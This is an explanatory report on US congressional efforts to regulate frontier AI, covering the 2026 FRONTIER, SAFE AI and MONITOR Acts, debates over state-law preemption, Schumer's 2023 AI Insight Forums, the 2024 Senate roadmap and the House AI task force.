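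The most controversial part of the draft was a clause that would have preempted, or overridden, state laws for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the clause as focused on laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the clause "sweeping". He considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the preemption made it harmful overall as written. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

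This dispute is mainly about how well the federal rules would compare with the state rules they replaced. Developers would benefit from a single set of rules, and a strong national law would protect people in states that have none. But if the federal rules proved weak, states could not fill the gaps for three years, a long time given how fast AI is advancing.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists four other cosponsors, two from each party, and notes that the bill came only seven weeks after the draft. The bill would require risk management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon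 Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Beyer and Trahan organized the September letter to House leaders, which Obernolte also signed. Its 10 signatories described the recent AI incidents as "warning shots" and urged the House to take up bills on AI oversight, security and transparency, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. They did not all agree on what a frontier AI law should contain.

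### The bills of autumn 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier AI that Congress had by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws.

Beyer proposed the strictest of the three, the SAFE AI Act. He published an outline with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, on 19 November, the day he launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They released a draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their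 models took against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI without people. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Even if the president signed it by the middle of 2027, as Beyer hopes, they would not apply until around the end of 2028.

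The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organizations to test models.

### Where the co-chairs stand

Beyer opposes federal rules that would stop states from going further. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said the SAFE AI Act would be "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy also wanted to let Utah and other states set their own safeguards, so this position has at least some Republican support.

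Obernolte also supports federal safety rules but wants them to be uniform nationwide. He has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. The change on preemption is a likely reason, since the June draft would have overridden state laws and the revised bill would leave stronger ones in place.

The Senate co-chairs' views are less clear. When Heinrich reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in 2026, he said Congress must also "rein in" AI's potential harms, but he did not set out specific rules for developers. In July 2025, he and Rounds both voted to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill, but the vote was 99 to 1, so it is weak evidence of either senator's views. A senator could reject a moratorium without federal safeguards and still accept preemption in a law that included them. The MONITOR Act, the only Senate bill of the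 three, came from Schiff, who is not on Heinrich's list of caucus members.

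## How did Schumer's 2023 AI Insight Forums differ from the caucuses?

The AI Insight Forums were nine private meetings between September and December 2023 at which experts spoke to senators about AI. They were open to every senator. Chuck Schumer ran them with three other senators and, as majority leader at the time, largely decided what the Senate voted on. The Senate AI Caucus has lasted much longer than the forums but has never had such powerful support.

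### The Senate AI Working Group

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate panel to regulate AI. The next day Schumer held the first meeting of what became the Senate AI Working Group, with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. He had recruited all three before Altman testified, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*.

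The group drew heavily on the Senate AI Caucus. Heinrich and Rounds were the caucus's co-chairs, and Young was a member. Young had also been Schumer's main Republican partner on the CHIPS and Science Act, and Schumer hoped to reach a similar deal on AI. The caucus members brought knowledge of the subject and two Republican votes, while Schumer could give a bill time on the Senate floor. Rob Portman, by then retired, told Bloomberg Government that this was "the way Congress should work" but that he couldn't call it normal.

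At first the four senators discussed a comprehensive AI bill, and Rounds suggested one as broad as the NDAA, according to Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation*. Representative Don Beyer, then a vice chair of the House AI Caucus, told Axios that he expected separate bills on issues like bias and privacy, because big bills are "really hard to pass". Within a year, Schumer also switched to favoring separate bills.

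### Nine forums in three months

The group began with three closed briefings for senators in the summer of 2023. One was the first classified briefing for all senators that dealt only with AI. In June Schumer announced the forums, arguing that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a technology changing so quickly.

Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, listed the participants at each forum:

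| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening session on AI in general | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | The workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses, such as in finance and health | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
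| 8 | 6 December | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

These numbers add up to 165, though a few people came twice. The senators' own list has 31 names for the first forum, not 22. Nine organizations on that list have two people each, which would explain the difference.

The first forum was by far the most prominent. Its guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, along with union and civil rights leaders. Each guest spoke for three minutes before Schumer and Rounds led a discussion (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*). Other senators could submit written questions but not ask them aloud.

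Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and said everyone raised a hand. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a "role" could mean many things. The guests disagreed once they discussed details. For example, IBM's chief executive opposed licensing AI developers, which some other companies favoured.

Attendance fell sharply after the first forum. Axios (2023) reported that more than 60 senators came to the first morning session, but only about 20 came to any part of the second forum, according to VentureBeat. Miller lists just two senators besides the hosts at the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk.

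At that forum Schumer gave each guest 30 seconds to estimate the chance of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, said at least 10 percent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Miller that several people answered zero, and that nearly all of them had a financial interest in AI. Russell thought their interests had shaped their beliefs. That may be so, but people who expect no catastrophe are also more likely to invest in AI.

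Portman spoke at the ninth forum as the co-founder of the Senate AI Caucus and urged senators to continue its bipartisan lawmaking. Most of the other guests came from technology and defense companies or had worked in the military. Miller counted only two civil society groups and one union among the 21 guests, and thought the forum was perhaps the least balanced of the nine.

The press and public could not attend any of the forums, although Schumer had told reporters that later sessions might be open. The organizers published the guests' names and written statements, but outsiders cannot read how the guests responded to each other.

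### The forums and the caucuses compared

| | AI Insight Forums | House and Senate AI Caucuses |
|---|---|---|
| Who convened them | Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young | Lawmakers interested in AI, starting with two founders in each chamber |
| Backing from the majority leader | Schumer led them himself | None required |
| Open to which senators | All 100, and relevant staff | Any who choose to join the Senate caucus |
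| Public access | Closed, with written statements published | Varies by event |
| Duration | September to December 2023 | Since 2017 in the House and 2019 in the Senate |
| Product | A 31-page policy roadmap | Briefings, and bills that members sponsor |

The forums had no more formal power over bills than a caucus has, but Schumer could attract famous guests, who in turn attracted senators. The first forum drew about four times as many lawmakers as a typical House AI Caucus meeting in 2019, even though the Senate is much smaller than the House. Senator Cynthia Lummis had expected a "nothingburger" but said she learned a lot. Most senators did not keep attending, though, and a caucus is better suited to steady work with a few regular participants.

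### Closed doors and company executives

Senators from both parties objected to the format. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said it was "just plain wrong" for technology billionaires to lobby Congress in private without taking questions, according to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". John Thune of South Dakota, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, found the format inefficient because committees were already holding hearings and drafting bills.

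Rounds replied that closed doors prevented "grandstanding" and let senators ask about a subject they might not know well. This was a poor defense of the first forum, where senators could not ask questions aloud. It applies better to the later sessions, where the hosts could question guests and some participants found that people spoke more freely than at a hearing.

Critics also thought companies had too much influence. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, estimated that the people at the first forum were worth a combined $550 billion. But Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who attended, said the organizers had taken "a lot of care" over balance. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The complaint seems fair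 for the first and last forums, but less so for those in between.

### Outside-funded fellows

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* raised a different concern about influence. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity who was paid through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon's early money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Photographs showed Heinrich's and Rounds's fellows at the first forum.

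A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for fellows like these. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Raji worried that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from present harms, such as bias, to speculative dangers.

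Heinrich's office replied that the senator makes his own policy decisions and that senior aides supervise the fellow. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had "limited involvement" in AI policy. Rounds's office did not respond. Horizon said it does not pursue particular policies or select fellows for their views on long-term risk, and Open Philanthropy denied having a financial motive.

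Politico showed that the fellows had access, but it did not show that they changed any senator's position. If the fellows' backers wanted Congress to put catastrophic risk first, the document that came out of the forums must have disappointed them.

### The 2024 roadmap

The four senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Their most specific recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defense AI to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a figure from the National Security Commission on AI. NPR's *A bipartisan group of senators unveils a plan to tackle artificial intelligence* gave the target date as 2026. Schumer said a similar amount could go to defense.

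The senators also endorsed the CREATE AI Act, more funding for the government's AI testing and a comprehensive federal privacy law. They left most other questions to the committees of jurisdiction. Committees were to consider, for example:

- whether the law needed new standards to hold developers and users liable for harm
- whether developers should have to disclose what data they trained their models on
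- whether to ban "social scoring", in which a government uses AI to rate its citizens
- when the government should require tests of a model before its release

The senators encouraged companies developing advanced AI to test their systems thoroughly and hold back any that could not meet industry standards. They favoured rules based on what a model can do, not only on its size or the computing power used to train it. They asked committees to define AGI, judge how likely and how dangerous it was, and write a suitable policy. They also suggested a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it.

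Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) pointed out that the roadmap did not mention the risk of extinction. The roadmap does not use the word "extinction", but its introduction refers to "potential doomsday scenarios", and its AGI passage covers severe risks. The senators asked for more study of these risks but did not propose binding safeguards.

Companies were pleased with the roadmap. IBM's chief executive and BSA, a trade group for software firms, both praised it. Civil society groups were mostly disappointed. The heads of AI Now called the forums a "stalling tactic" (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*). Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and spoke at the second forum, thought the senators had compromised before the real negotiations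 began. Five days after the roadmap's release, the privacy group EPIC (2024) and 52 other organizations and advocates published a "shadow report" on AI harms and the existing research about them.

Schumer answered that the group had always meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports that he hoped the committees would produce bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of 2024. Rumman Chowdhury, who had briefed the group and found gaps in its work, was not surprised by the result, which she described as a guidance document that a bipartisan group had written for senators, many of them facing re-election.

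Schumer's answer is reasonable procedurally, since four senators could not have written laws for every committee. But it doesn't explain why the roadmap was much vaguer about rules than about spending. The group named specific research bills it wanted passed, and it could have done the same for bills on liability or testing. The most likely reason is that its members agreed on research but not on regulation.

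### The House task force

House leaders instead created a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. On 20 February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed 12 members. The members came from the main committees that handle AI, according to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024). Jay Obernolte chaired the task force, with Ted Lieu as co-chair.

Like the Senate group, the task force had the support of party leaders and relied on people from the existing caucus. It included every leader of the House AI Caucus except Michael McCaul: Anna Eshoo, Beyer and Obernolte. Unlike a caucus, it was not open to any member who wanted to join, and it had a specific job, which was to write a report.

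The House task force delivered its report in December 2024. The report ran to 273 pages and made more than 80 recommendations, and all 24 members endorsed 14 specific bills, according to Nextgov. That was a more concrete agreement than the Senate group had reached, but it came only a few weeks before the Congress ended, and none of the 14 bills had received a vote in the full House.

Lieu called the report "only the first step" in the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*. He added that AI was changing so fast that "we don't know what we don't know".

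### What became of the proposals

When Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, Thune, who had criticized the forums, replaced Schumer as majority leader. The roadmap no longer had a sponsor who could bring bills to the floor.

But the change of control explains only part of what happened. Schumer remained majority leader for more than seven months after the roadmap came out, but the CREATE AI Act did not get a floor vote in that time. In May 2024, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections, a subject Schumer had called especially urgent, and none became law before the November election.

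At least one later law matches a suggestion in the roadmap. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The working group had supported considering legislation on this problem. The bill's lead sponsors, Ted Cruz of Texas and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, were not in the working group, so the forums probably contributed little to the law.

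The task force's bills also stalled. Beyer told Nextgov that by mid-2025 their sponsors had reintroduced all 14, but no committee had taken them up. Members of both parties were urging Johnson to create a second task force. In late September 2026, Congress still looked unlikely to act on AI before the midterms, except perhaps to pass a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

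The task force may have had more influence through its members than through its report. Three members, Obernolte, Beyer and Sara Jacobs, later helped write the frontier AI bills of 2026.
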